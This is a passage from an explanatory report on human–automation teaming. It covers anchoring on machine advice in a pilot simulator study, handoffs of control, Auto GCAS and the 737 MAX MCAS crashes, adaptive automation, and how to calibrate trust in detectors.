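Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person review the machine's answers. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative. The 2026 analysis had more evidence and found better results, including more synergy (p = .031), when people and AI divided the labor.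 Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some apparent differences could be due to chance.

### Anchoring on the machine's first answer

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, is one reason people with a good adviser perform worse than they could. They start from the machine's recommendation rather than the situation and look for reasons to reject it, so they may never think of a factor the machine left out.

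Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose where to land when they could not continue to their destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of the software, all of which had a table of nearby airports with runway, weather and fuel information. Some versions recommended up to three airports in an emergency. Others gave hints, during normal flight as well as in emergencies, by marking possible problems such as a wet runway in yellow or red.

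In one scenario, a power failure had closed Hamburg airport. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for traffic. Other planes bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which had filled up in the real incident behind the scenario. The researchers counted pilots as relying too much on the software if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover | p, compared with the table only |
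|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | .02 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | .14 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | .28 |

The recommendations seem to have led experienced pilots to make an error that most of them would not have made alone. They made the error an estimated six times as likely, but each group had only eight pilots, so the size of the effect is very uncertain (95 percent interval: 0.92 to 39 times).

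The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that the software considered only what was in the table. This warning, which is similar to MITRE's requirement that software disclose what it left out, did not prevent the error. A general warning may be too easy to forget. Stating beside the recommendation that the software had not checked traffic at Hanover might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

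Hints can bias people too. The software marked the slightly wet runway in Berlin in red, and several pilots found the color hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots who had only the table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Designers who replace recommendations with hints therefore still have to decide what to mark in red.

Even a "what if" tool can reinforce an opinion. The pilots could change the criteria behind the recommendations, and some did so when the software did not recommend their preferred airport. If relaxing a criterion brought that airport to the top, they took this as confirmation. One pilot could not get the software to recommend the preferred airport, and then reconsidered. Designers could make "what if" tests more useful by prompting people to look for conditions under which their preferred plan fails, as the planner did by adding rain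 to the supply plan.

### Asking first and showing evidence

One proposed remedy for anchoring is to ask for the person's judgment before showing the machine's. Another is to make people wait before they see the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on these methods and report that they work, but that users dislike them and get no help while they decide. Almost all the research they reviewed on recommendations used simple, artificial tasks and non-experts, so it is weak evidence about pilots or planners.

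Several pilots nevertheless suggested that the software ask for the user's plan first. One compared this to how a captain should consult a first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer will probably agree, and the crew loses a second opinion. Asking first seems suited to the supply plan, where the planner has a day to work and can sketch a route before the software flags problems with it. It is harder to justify when a passenger has had a heart attack and the crew has little time.

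A machine can instead show evidence rather than an answer, as the hints did. The hints looked better than recommendations in the Hanover scenario, but applying the researchers' statistical test directly to the two groups (six pilots against four) gives a p value of about .30. Comparing recommendations alone with the version that had both features (six against three) gives about .16. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

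After an engine failure, pilots with hints alone decided 99 seconds faster than those with only the table, and pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 119 seconds faster. Pilots with recommendations alone decided 85 seconds faster, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Checking a recommendation that arrives without warning takes time. Pilots who had used the hints during normal flight often had a plan already and could use the recommendation to confirm it.

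All 32 pilots accepted hints, whereas 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. But 30 said the most valuable feature was having so much information in one place, which even the simplest version provided. A project with little money might do better to build a good table first and add advice later.

Zhang's team also describes a system that shows pathologists which parts of an image might contain a tumor, but not how the software classified them. Its designers set it to miss as few tumors as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked areas can be fairly confident about the rest. The system directs attention without giving pathologists an answer to anchor on. Software that searches drone pictures for earthquake survivors could mark areas in the same way. But people would then depend on the software to choose where they look, and may miss a survivor outside the marked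 areas.

Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence ratings significantly changed the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone more when it included explanations (p = .002), but this does not show that people became better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

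### Loss of skill

Machine support can also weaken the human skills it depends on. Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies to advice. A planner who spends years approving the software's routes may become worse at devising routes and at noticing bad ones.

The experiments described so far cannot show whether this happens. Zhang's sessions lasted about 90 minutes and Jei's about three hours, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their averages do not establish the effect on learning or keeping skills. They cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning in high school mathematics. But failing to learn a skill is different from losing one, and an experienced planner may be less vulnerable than a student.

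An organization can look for skill loss by testing people without the software, both before introducing it and at intervals afterward. It can also use the software in ways that preserve practice, for example by having planners regularly produce a plan themselves and then ask the software to critique it. The hints in normal flight may have a similar benefit, because they encourage pilots to keep thinking about where they would land. Nine pilots said this kind of continuous support helped them get to know the system and stay aware of the situation. For tasks too rare to practice, such as replacing the part that fails once in ten years, the prompt to review the procedure is probably the best substitute.

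### Trust in a tool that is usually right

A tool that improves average performance gives people good reason to trust it, and that trust makes its occasional mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a planning tool gives bad advice at random, 1 percent of the time. About 60 percent of planners will see no bad advice in their first 50 plans (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). They will start to check less before they have seen what a mistake looks like. Some will not recognize a mistake even after it happens, because they never learn how the plan they rejected would have turned out.

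The pilots' experience was a small version of this. Zhang's team began with an engine failure for which the software gave good advice, so that pilots would trust it. All eight pilots who had recommendations alone chose its top recommendation in that scenario and in the next, a medical emergency. Nearly all the pilots without recommendations made the same choices, so agreeing with the software was reasonable. Six of the eight then made the error of following it to Hanover. Every pilot had the scenarios in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier successes caused this error.

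People can lose trust in an assistant when they notice its mistakes. Seven pilots said that highlights must make sense to be useful, and many disagreed with the red mark for a slightly wet runway. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which badly timed help also frustrated people and reduced their trust. People may therefore lose trust in an assistant over a harmless interruption, yet still trust it after a serious error that nobody noticed.

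The right amount of reliance also depends on how accurate the user is. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both when judging hotel reviews and when classifying birds. People would have done better on the reviews if they had accepted all its answers, but worse on the birds, because they classified birds more accurately than the AI did. To decide how far to rely on a machine, people therefore need to know its accuracy, their own accuracy, and the cases on which the machine tends to fail.

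## When should control pass between the human and the machine?

An operator who can tell that a machine is going wrong still needs a way to take over. McDermott and colleagues cover this under the theme of directability. Their adaptability theme covers what the machine should do when something unexpected happens, including when its operator is overloaded. The 35 requirements in these two themes are fairly clear about what an operator must be able to do, but much less clear about when the machine may act without permission.

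### Redirecting, overriding and changing the level of automation

The mildest form of directability is redirection, in which the operator changes the machine's priorities or assumptions while it keeps running. In one of the guide's examples, the operator adjusts which sensors the software monitors first when a commander's information needs change. In another, someone planning a reconnaissance mission marks the areas where stealth is critical and those where constant surveillance matters most.

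An override gives the operator partial or full manual control. The guide says the automation must not stop operators from exceeding normal operating limits when they consider it necessary. For example, a pilot may have to turn harder than usual to avoid another aircraft. But this freedom also lets a confused pilot damage the aircraft for no reason.

Operators should also be able to switch automation on and off quickly, and to change its level. Two requirements conflict over who chooses the level. Under one, the operator helps the automation select it, while under the other, the operator determines the right level and sets it. If an engineer copies both into a contract, it will be unclear who makes the final choice.

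A handoff can also begin without a command. In one example, an operator puts their hands on a drone's controls, and the system infers that they are about to fly it manually. This could save a step in an emergency, but people also touch controls by accident. If the autopilot disengaged at the first touch, the drone might be left with nobody flying it. It would probably be safer to show that a handoff is pending and keep the autopilot flying until the operator moves the stick.

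### Coping with surprises

An adaptable system needs more than one way to recognize a problem and recover from it. A drone that navigates only by GPS may get lost if someone jams the signal, whereas one that can also follow landmarks may get home. The second method doesn't help against a fault that disables both, such as the failure of a processor they share.

The guide also recommends that automation allocate resources gradually and leave room for later changes. An operator with ten drones could send out eight and keep two to replace losses or search a district that starts to look more promising. If nothing goes wrong, the search would take a quarter longer than with all ten, so the reserve is worth having only if losses or changes of plan are fairly common.

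A failing system should degrade gracefully, which means giving the operator time to recover. In the guide's example of a radio link to an autonomous vehicle, the system should report early signs of trouble rather than lose the link without warning, then estimate where the vehicle is and when the link will return. This matters because a drone flying at 15 meters a second travels 600 meters in a 40-second outage. The system should also alert the operator shortly before the link returns, rather than reboot when it does.

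Two other requirements are that the automation must keep itself safe when the operator is absent (an unconscious pilot is an extreme case) and when it receives incorrect information (a faulty sensor is an ordinary case).

### Who has the final say?

The MITRE guide's recommendations on final authority conflict because they come from different sources. The rule that automation must always remain subordinate to the operator comes from Billings's *Aviation Automation*, while the advice to consider giving it the final say in some time-critical decisions comes from Lee and See. A designer can follow both by considering the idea and rejecting it, but giving automation the final say in even one decision breaks Billings's rule.

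McDermott and colleagues justify human control by saying that people know things the software does not and are accountable for the result. The argument for machine authority is speed, since some emergencies are over before a person can notice the problem, understand it and act.

Designers can resolve part of the conflict by treating permission and veto separately. A machine can act without permission and still be subordinate if the operator can stop it. But a veto only helps if the operator is able to use it well. An unconscious pilot can't use it at all, and a disoriented pilot may stop a maneuver that would have saved the aircraft.

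### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is for pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

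On the F-16, the software combines navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. The converging chevrons warn the pilot as the moment for action approaches. The software waits until the last moment when a recovery is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't need to act, but can override the software.

Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would interfere with their work.

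It also leaves almost no time to ask permission. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a March 2021 incident over the Pacific. An F-22 pilot lost sight of another aircraft in a practice dogfight and, while looking for it, entered a dive at about 800 miles per hour with the nose 42 degrees down. The software took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

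If the aircraft was moving in the direction its nose pointed, its rate of descent was:

800 mph ≈ 1,173 feet per second

1,173 × sin 42° ≈ 785 feet per second

The aircraft would have hit the water in just under six seconds. The recovery used 2,790 feet of height, so the software could have waited only about two more seconds (1,730 / 785 ≈ 2.2). In that time, a pilot busy searching for another aircraft would have had to notice a request for permission, understand it and respond.

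In a slower descent, the decision can stay with the pilot. In December 2016, a disoriented F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water. The pilot recovered without the software taking control.

Unlike the F-16's software, the F-22's uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. This is a kind of advance consent, because the pilot decides calmly beforehand where the software should step in, and the software can then act without a response from the pilot during the emergency.

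### How well has it worked?

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, probably because it is the older source.

Counting saves takes judgment. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves, including the incidents over the Pacific and the Gulf. Lockheed Martin counted only one, in Alaska in June 2020, when the software pulled a disoriented pilot out of an inverted dive. Lockheed lacked the data for its usual analysis and followed the conclusion of another Defense Department safety office. The Gulf incident is a save only if the pilot would not have noticed the descent without the alert.

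A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary interventions. Still, some individual saves are hard to dispute. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system activated.

The Air Force is expanding and upgrading the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin installing the system on two types of carrier aircraft.

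### Do pilots trust it?

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the air safety investigators' society ASASI, describes pilots' initial "fierce resistance" to the system despite its potential to save lives. Development had begun by 1983, about three decades before the system entered service. The presentation attributes the later growth of trust to visibility, transparent design, repeated revision, and extensive interviews and surveys of pilots.

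*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on training, on how often the system activated unnecessarily, and on whether it maneuvered as a pilot would. A late, familiar maneuver therefore helps pilots accept the system as well as helping the mission.

Researchers also studied pilots in operational squadrons. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* surveyed 142 F-16 pilots soon after the system entered service. The results supported a model that relates pilots' use of the system to how useful and easy to use they think it is. In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that the sources of operational pilots' trust included the pilots' own characteristics, the situation, and what they had learned about the system.

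For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, partly because it had saved lives. The researchers also found that the cue showing when the system was about to act could change how pilots flew. Pilots may be tempted to use the remaining margin if they can see exactly how much they have.

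These studies are good evidence about pilots' attitudes but weaker evidence about their reliance on the system. The system runs in the background, so it can save a pilot who distrusts it, as long as the pilot leaves it on. Whether pilots switch it off or take more risks because they have it matters more than their attitudes, but interviews and surveys can't measure either behavior directly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

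The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without permission. It moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, seemed too high. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

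Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the crashes as a tug-of-war between people and a machine with competing plans. MCAS acted on an incorrect angle-of-attack reading and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. The system had no way to detect and resolve this conflict.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was miscalibrated on this aircraft. The alert that should have warned the pilots that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work. The flight manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS.

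The pilots had ways to override MCAS. Switches on the control column interrupted it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the column did not stop it. Two other switches cut off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, but the crew that crashed did not identify the problem in time.

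By the second crash, pilots had received instructions to use the cutoff switches. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew used them but then could not move the stabilizer by hand. The electric motor later started working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS at the time of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Navigation data, aircraft performance and a terrain map | One angle-of-attack sensor at a time |
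| Warning before it acts | Converging chevrons | None |
| Action | A roll to wings level and a pull-up | Nose-down movements that could repeat while the sensor reading stayed high |
| Override | Available to the pilot throughout | Temporary with the column switches, lasting with the cutoff switches |
| Pilots' knowledge | Developers consulted pilots, and training covered the system | No guidance in manuals or training before the first crash |

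The two systems differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but repetition seems especially important. A fighter pilot usually loses some height and misses an opportunity after one mistaken pull-up, whereas each mistaken movement of the stabilizer made the airliner harder to control.

A general requirement for an override would not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS already had an override. The requirement that automation stay safe when it receives incorrect information was more relevant. An override also has to work in the conditions where pilots will need it, and they have to recognize that they need it.

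The Federal Aviation Administration required changes to MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column. It still activates without the pilots' approval, but a wrong activation should do much less harm.

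### How adaptive automation works

Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds in an emergency. Adaptive automation can move tasks back and forth throughout a job, in a repeating loop:

1. **Monitoring:** the software collects data about the situation and the operator. The framework from Cleland-Huang and colleagues includes the operator's goals, workload and response times, which might come from screen inputs, hand controllers or eye trackers.
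2. **Estimating:** the software uses the data to judge whether the operator needs help.
3. **Adapting:** the software takes over a task, returns one or changes how it presents information. This changes the operator's workload, and the loop begins again.

The hardest part of deciding when to pass control is often estimating the operator's workload. A drone operator who takes longer to respond may be overloaded, or may be examining one difficult picture. In the second case, software that takes over the pictures will interrupt work that was going well.

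Even with an accurate workload estimate, control can switch back and forth repeatedly if the software reacts to every change. Suppose the software takes over route planning when estimated workload rises above 60 out of 100, and returns the task when workload falls below 60. An operator at 65 loses the task, which reduces their workload to 50. The software then returns the task, which raises their workload to 65, so the software takes over the task again.

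A separate lower limit prevents this. If the software returns the task only when workload falls below 40, the operator can stay at 50 without another handoff. Moving one task changes workload by 15 points in this case, so the gap between the limits has to be larger than that. A wider gap makes handoffs rarer but leaves operators with too much or too little to do for longer.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of trigger for software to step in: events, such as an equipment failure; the operator's state, such as high workload; and the operator's performance, such as a rise in errors. A hybrid trigger might require both high workload and a drop in performance.

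### Does more automation make recovery harder?

The 2014 meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation had more control over a task or handled later stages of it, such as choosing an action rather than just analyzing information.

Many of the experiments did not report enough data to calculate the size of an effect, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

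| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | <.001 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | .031 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |

More automation improved routine performance but tended to make recovery harder when the automation failed. The evidence for the improvement is stronger. The p values come from one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p values, and only the result for routine performance would remain below .05.

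The tradeoff was sharpest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery average may be unreliable, because the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured recovery. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the data.

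Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Most of the 18 experiments also used students as participants. It is still sensible for designers to be careful at the boundary between analysis and choice, because someone who has been choosing actions will probably have less to work out when the software stops.

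### Does adaptive automation avoid the tradeoff?

Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. With adaptive automation, the average improvement in Hedges' g was about 0.35 for task performance (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.60) and 0.30 for safety and failure handling (0.05 to 0.55). Workload fell by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75), and trust rose by about 0.40, though the trust estimate is less certain.

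Johnson concludes that adaptive automation can reduce the harm that high levels of fixed automation do to recovery. This is plausible because occasional tasks keep operators involved. But the averages combine comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work. An improvement over manual work may come from having automation at all rather than from its ability to adapt.

The figures are also best treated as approximate, because all three stated intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average. That would be a surprising coincidence if they had been calculated precisely for different outcomes. The safety results mostly come from substitutes for accidents, such as situation awareness and responses to simulated failures.

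Johnson found the largest benefits when the operator's state triggered the automation, smaller ones when events triggered it, and the smallest and least consistent when the operator's performance did. In some of the earlier experiments Johnson reviewed, performance triggers increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. An operator who makes a small mistake may be about to correct it, and may resent losing the task. Performance triggers can also act too late, since errors often appear only after the operator is overloaded.

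There is little evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves skills. Only two of the studies had people do the task manually afterward. One found no significant difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

### Should handoffs need consent?

Johnson's closest comparison is between adaptive systems, which change the division of work themselves, and adaptable ones, which let the operator change it. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, people under high stress used more active strategies and were more self-confident with adaptable automation. This is consistent with the Army aviator experiment, in which voluntary handoffs led to better radio performance and comprehension than forced ones. But starting a handoff is different from approving one that a machine suggests, so neither result shows the effect of consent alone.

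Requests for consent also take up the operator's attention when they have least to spare. If a drone operator receives six requests a minute and needs four seconds to answer each, answering takes 40 percent of their time. Operators could avoid this by agreeing to some handoffs in advance. Before the search starts, for example, the operator could allow the software to send drones back to recharge whenever more than three need attention at once. The software would report what it had done, and the operator could reverse it.

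The available time is probably the best guide to how much consent to require. If the operator has minutes, the software can suggest a handoff and wait. If the operator has seconds, it can announce what it will do and proceed unless the operator objects. If there is no time to object, as in the F-22's dive, the software has to act first, and its designers need strong evidence that it will rarely be wrong and that the operator can undo its mistakes.

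Handing a task back to the operator needs more care than taking one over. If the software takes a task and the operator doesn't notice, both may try to do it, but if the software returns a task and the operator doesn't notice, nobody will do it. The software should therefore keep the task until the operator confirms the handoff. If it can't continue and the operator doesn't respond, it needs a safe fallback, such as having the drone hover or land.

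## How can design bring trust into line with what the machine can do?

An operator who can take over from a machine must still judge whether doing so would help. Operators are more likely to judge correctly if their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do in that situation. People who sell automation tend to talk about raising trust instead. Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Epirus, a counter-drone company, described the challenge as "building that trust" at an Air Force conference in September 2026. Building trust is the right aim only if crews currently trust the weapon less than its performance warrants.

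### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment, rather than to the whole system or its long-term average.

Calibration alone is not enough. The MITRE guide describes a drone's targeting system that is 99 percent accurate over land but misses 22 percent of targets over water. An operator who expects its average performance everywhere is right overall but has poor resolution. An operator with high specificity would judge the drone's route planner separately from its target detector, and would trust the detector less when the drone was over water.

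People can make such distinctions. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. How finely people distinguish depends on what the display shows them and what they are trying to do.

### How do researchers measure it?

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort measures of trust into questionnaires, behavior and physiological signals. Questionnaires, the most common, show how much people say they trust a machine, but not whether that trust is warranted.

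Some researchers ask people whether their trust matches the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses this method and calls the result "self-assessed" calibration, because a direct assessment needs independent evidence of how well the system performs. A tester could measure calibration more directly by asking operators how many of the next 100 targets over water the detector will find. If an operator says 95 and the detector finds 78, the operator has overestimated it by 17 targets.

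Even an accurate estimate of an operator's trust does not show what the operator will do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and use of it, and found that the average correlation between the two was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A team that makes its software more reliable and then surveys users about their trust may therefore overestimate how much the users' behavior has changed.

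Behavior alone is also an ambiguous sign of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a machine when only one of them considers it trustworthy. The amount of reliance is also a poor measure of its quality, since an operator who relies on the machine completely accepts its errors too.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that compared people's reliance on advice with whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In most of the studies, people made a decision in steps, so researchers could compare their judgment before and after the advice.

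The table shows why the first judgment matters, using invented results for an operator who decides whether each of 100 pictures shows a survivor.

| First judgment | Machine's advice | Pictures | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the right answer in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps the right answer in 6 |
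| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the wrong answer |

The operator and the machine agreed from the start on 68 of the 100 pictures. Those pictures count toward their final agreement on 89, which can therefore look like heavy reliance. Only the other 32 show how the operator handles disagreement. On these, the operator accepted 15 of the machine's 20 correct answers but rejected only 6 of its 12 wrong ones. The operator finished with 81 right answers, compared with 72 for the operator alone and 80 for the machine alone. An engineer who saw only the agreement rate or the final score would miss that the operator is poor at rejecting bad advice.

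### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See argue that trust in automation has three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it is and has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its developers built it and whether its use matches their intent. These bases are adapted from research on trust between people, where the corresponding qualities are ability, integrity and benevolence.

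People infer one basis of trust from another, and can be wrong when they know only one. Suppose a drone's detector has found every pedestrian in a week of trials on city streets. An operator who knows only this record (performance) will probably expect it to find earthquake survivors. An operator who knows that it detects upright figures (process), because its developers built it to count pedestrians (purpose), can predict that it will miss people lying in rubble. Lee and See also report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one.

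McDermott and colleagues require the interface to provide information about all three bases. The table shows which basis each piece of their more specific advice mainly supports, with examples for the survivor search.

| Basis | Advice in the MITRE guide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Show where the automation is reliable, where it needs closer oversight and where it is unacceptable; explain past drops in performance; minimize false alarms | "Misses more people after dark. Do not use in smoke." |
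| Process | Show how it reached a result, what it assumed, where the information came from, how certain that information is and when someone last updated it | "Assumes that the street map is correct. Map updated before the earthquake." |
| Purpose | Show what the automation is for | "Built to find people in the open, not under debris." |

Army planners whom McDermott's team interviewed wanted a history showing who had changed a piece of information, when they changed it, and when other users received the change. They also wanted an explanation of how the system calculated its confidence in a recommendation. A figure of 80 percent means little to a planner who doesn't know whether it describes the quality of the data or the chance that the plan will succeed.

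The guide also recommends making faults predictable. Lee and See found good support for this. In experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, since they can compensate for an error they expect.

A less capable machine can be the better choice if its failures are easier to predict. Suppose a complex detector finds 95 percent of survivors, with no pattern to its misses, while a simpler one finds 90 percent and misses only people under trees. If operators check the trees themselves and find 80 percent of the people the simpler detector missed, the team finds 98 percent of survivors. Operators using the complex detector would have to search everywhere to improve on its result. Lee and See raise this tradeoff as an open research question.

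Displays can also change trust for reasons unrelated to how well the system works. Lee and See describe experiments in which more realistic images made people trust and rely on a target-cueing system more, and pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A better use of appearance is to convey information. In one experiment, brightness showed how reliable each source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones.

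### What does it mean when a detector is silent?

The notice from the targeting system shows an operator how often the system misses a target. During a flight, the operator instead needs to know how likely a scene is to contain a target when the system has not raised an alert. Bayes' rule, which calculates how evidence changes a probability, gives the answer.

It needs two figures that the guide does not provide. Assume that one scene in ten contains a target, and that the system raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the scenes without one. Assume also that "99% accurate" means that the system finds 99 percent of targets over land. The probability that a silent scene contains a target is then:

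(miss rate × share of scenes with a target) / (share of all scenes that are silent)

Over land: (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.001 / 0.883 ≈ 0.1%

Over water: (0.22 × 0.10) / (0.22 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.022 / 0.904 ≈ 2.4%

When the system gives no alert, a target is present in about one scene in 880 over land, but one in 41 over water. The reliability of alerts changes much less, with about 85 percent correct over land and 81 percent over water. An operator moving from land to water should therefore treat alerts much as before, but be far more suspicious when there is no alert. Telling operators to "trust it less over water" would be poor advice, because it could also lead them to ignore alerts.

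Reading "99% accurate" as a detection rate is a simplification, since it could also mean that the system judges 99 percent of all scenes correctly. That second reading conflicts with the other assumptions, because with a 2 percent false-alarm rate even a system that found every target would judge only 98.2 percent of scenes correctly. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when targets are rare, because a detector that never raises an alert is 99.9 percent accurate if one scene in a thousand contains a target.

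As in the search for earthquake survivors, most alerts become false when targets are rare:

| Scenes with a target | False alerts, land | False alerts, water | Silent scenes with a target, land | Silent scenes with a target, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 19% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 72% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 96% | 0.001% | 0.02% |

A detector that looks trustworthy in a trial full of targets can therefore seem broken on a real patrol. For half of its alerts to be correct, its false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of scenes that contain a target. If one scene in a thousand contains a target, the rate has to be about 0.1 percent rather than 2 percent. The last two columns can have the opposite effect and make the system seem too trustworthy. The absence of an alert looks safer as targets become rarer, but the system still misses 22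 percent of the targets over water.

Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert and "reliance", in a narrow sense, to mean not checking when there is no alert. According to *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, found the same pattern in a simulated drone task, although false alarms and misses affected trust ratings similarly. A trust questionnaire would show that trust had fallen, but not whether operators had begun to ignore alerts or to check when there was no alert. The designer needs to know which before changing the alert threshold.

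### What changes people's trust?

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports that a 2011 meta-analysis found trust in robots to be most strongly associated with factors related to the robot and its performance. Two larger meta-analyses allow a rough comparison between trust in automation and trust in people. The table gives the average correlation between trust and each group of factors.

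| Who or what people trust | Factors in the trusted party | Factors in the person who trusts | Factors in the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation (2016) | 0.41 | 0.16 | Too few studies |
| Other people (2023) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The figures for automation come from *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), which drew its correlations from 16 studies. A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to about 17 percent of the variation in trust (0.41²), and one of 0.16 to less than 3 percent. This suggests that designers have more to gain from improving the machine than from selecting trusting operators. But in the analysis's 30 studies that compared groups or conditions, the effects were almost equal, at 0.53 standard deviations for automation factors and 0.49 for human ones. Differences among people may therefore matter more than the correlations suggest.

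*How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) draws its figures on trust between people from 338 studies. A person's perceived trustworthiness correlated with their expertise (0.41), their reliability (0.32) and a shared understanding of the work (0.42). It also correlated with transparency (0.48), but only two samples measured this. These correlations don't establish causes, since colleagues who trust each other may talk more and so come to share an understanding. They also don't show that people would respond to a machine in the same way.

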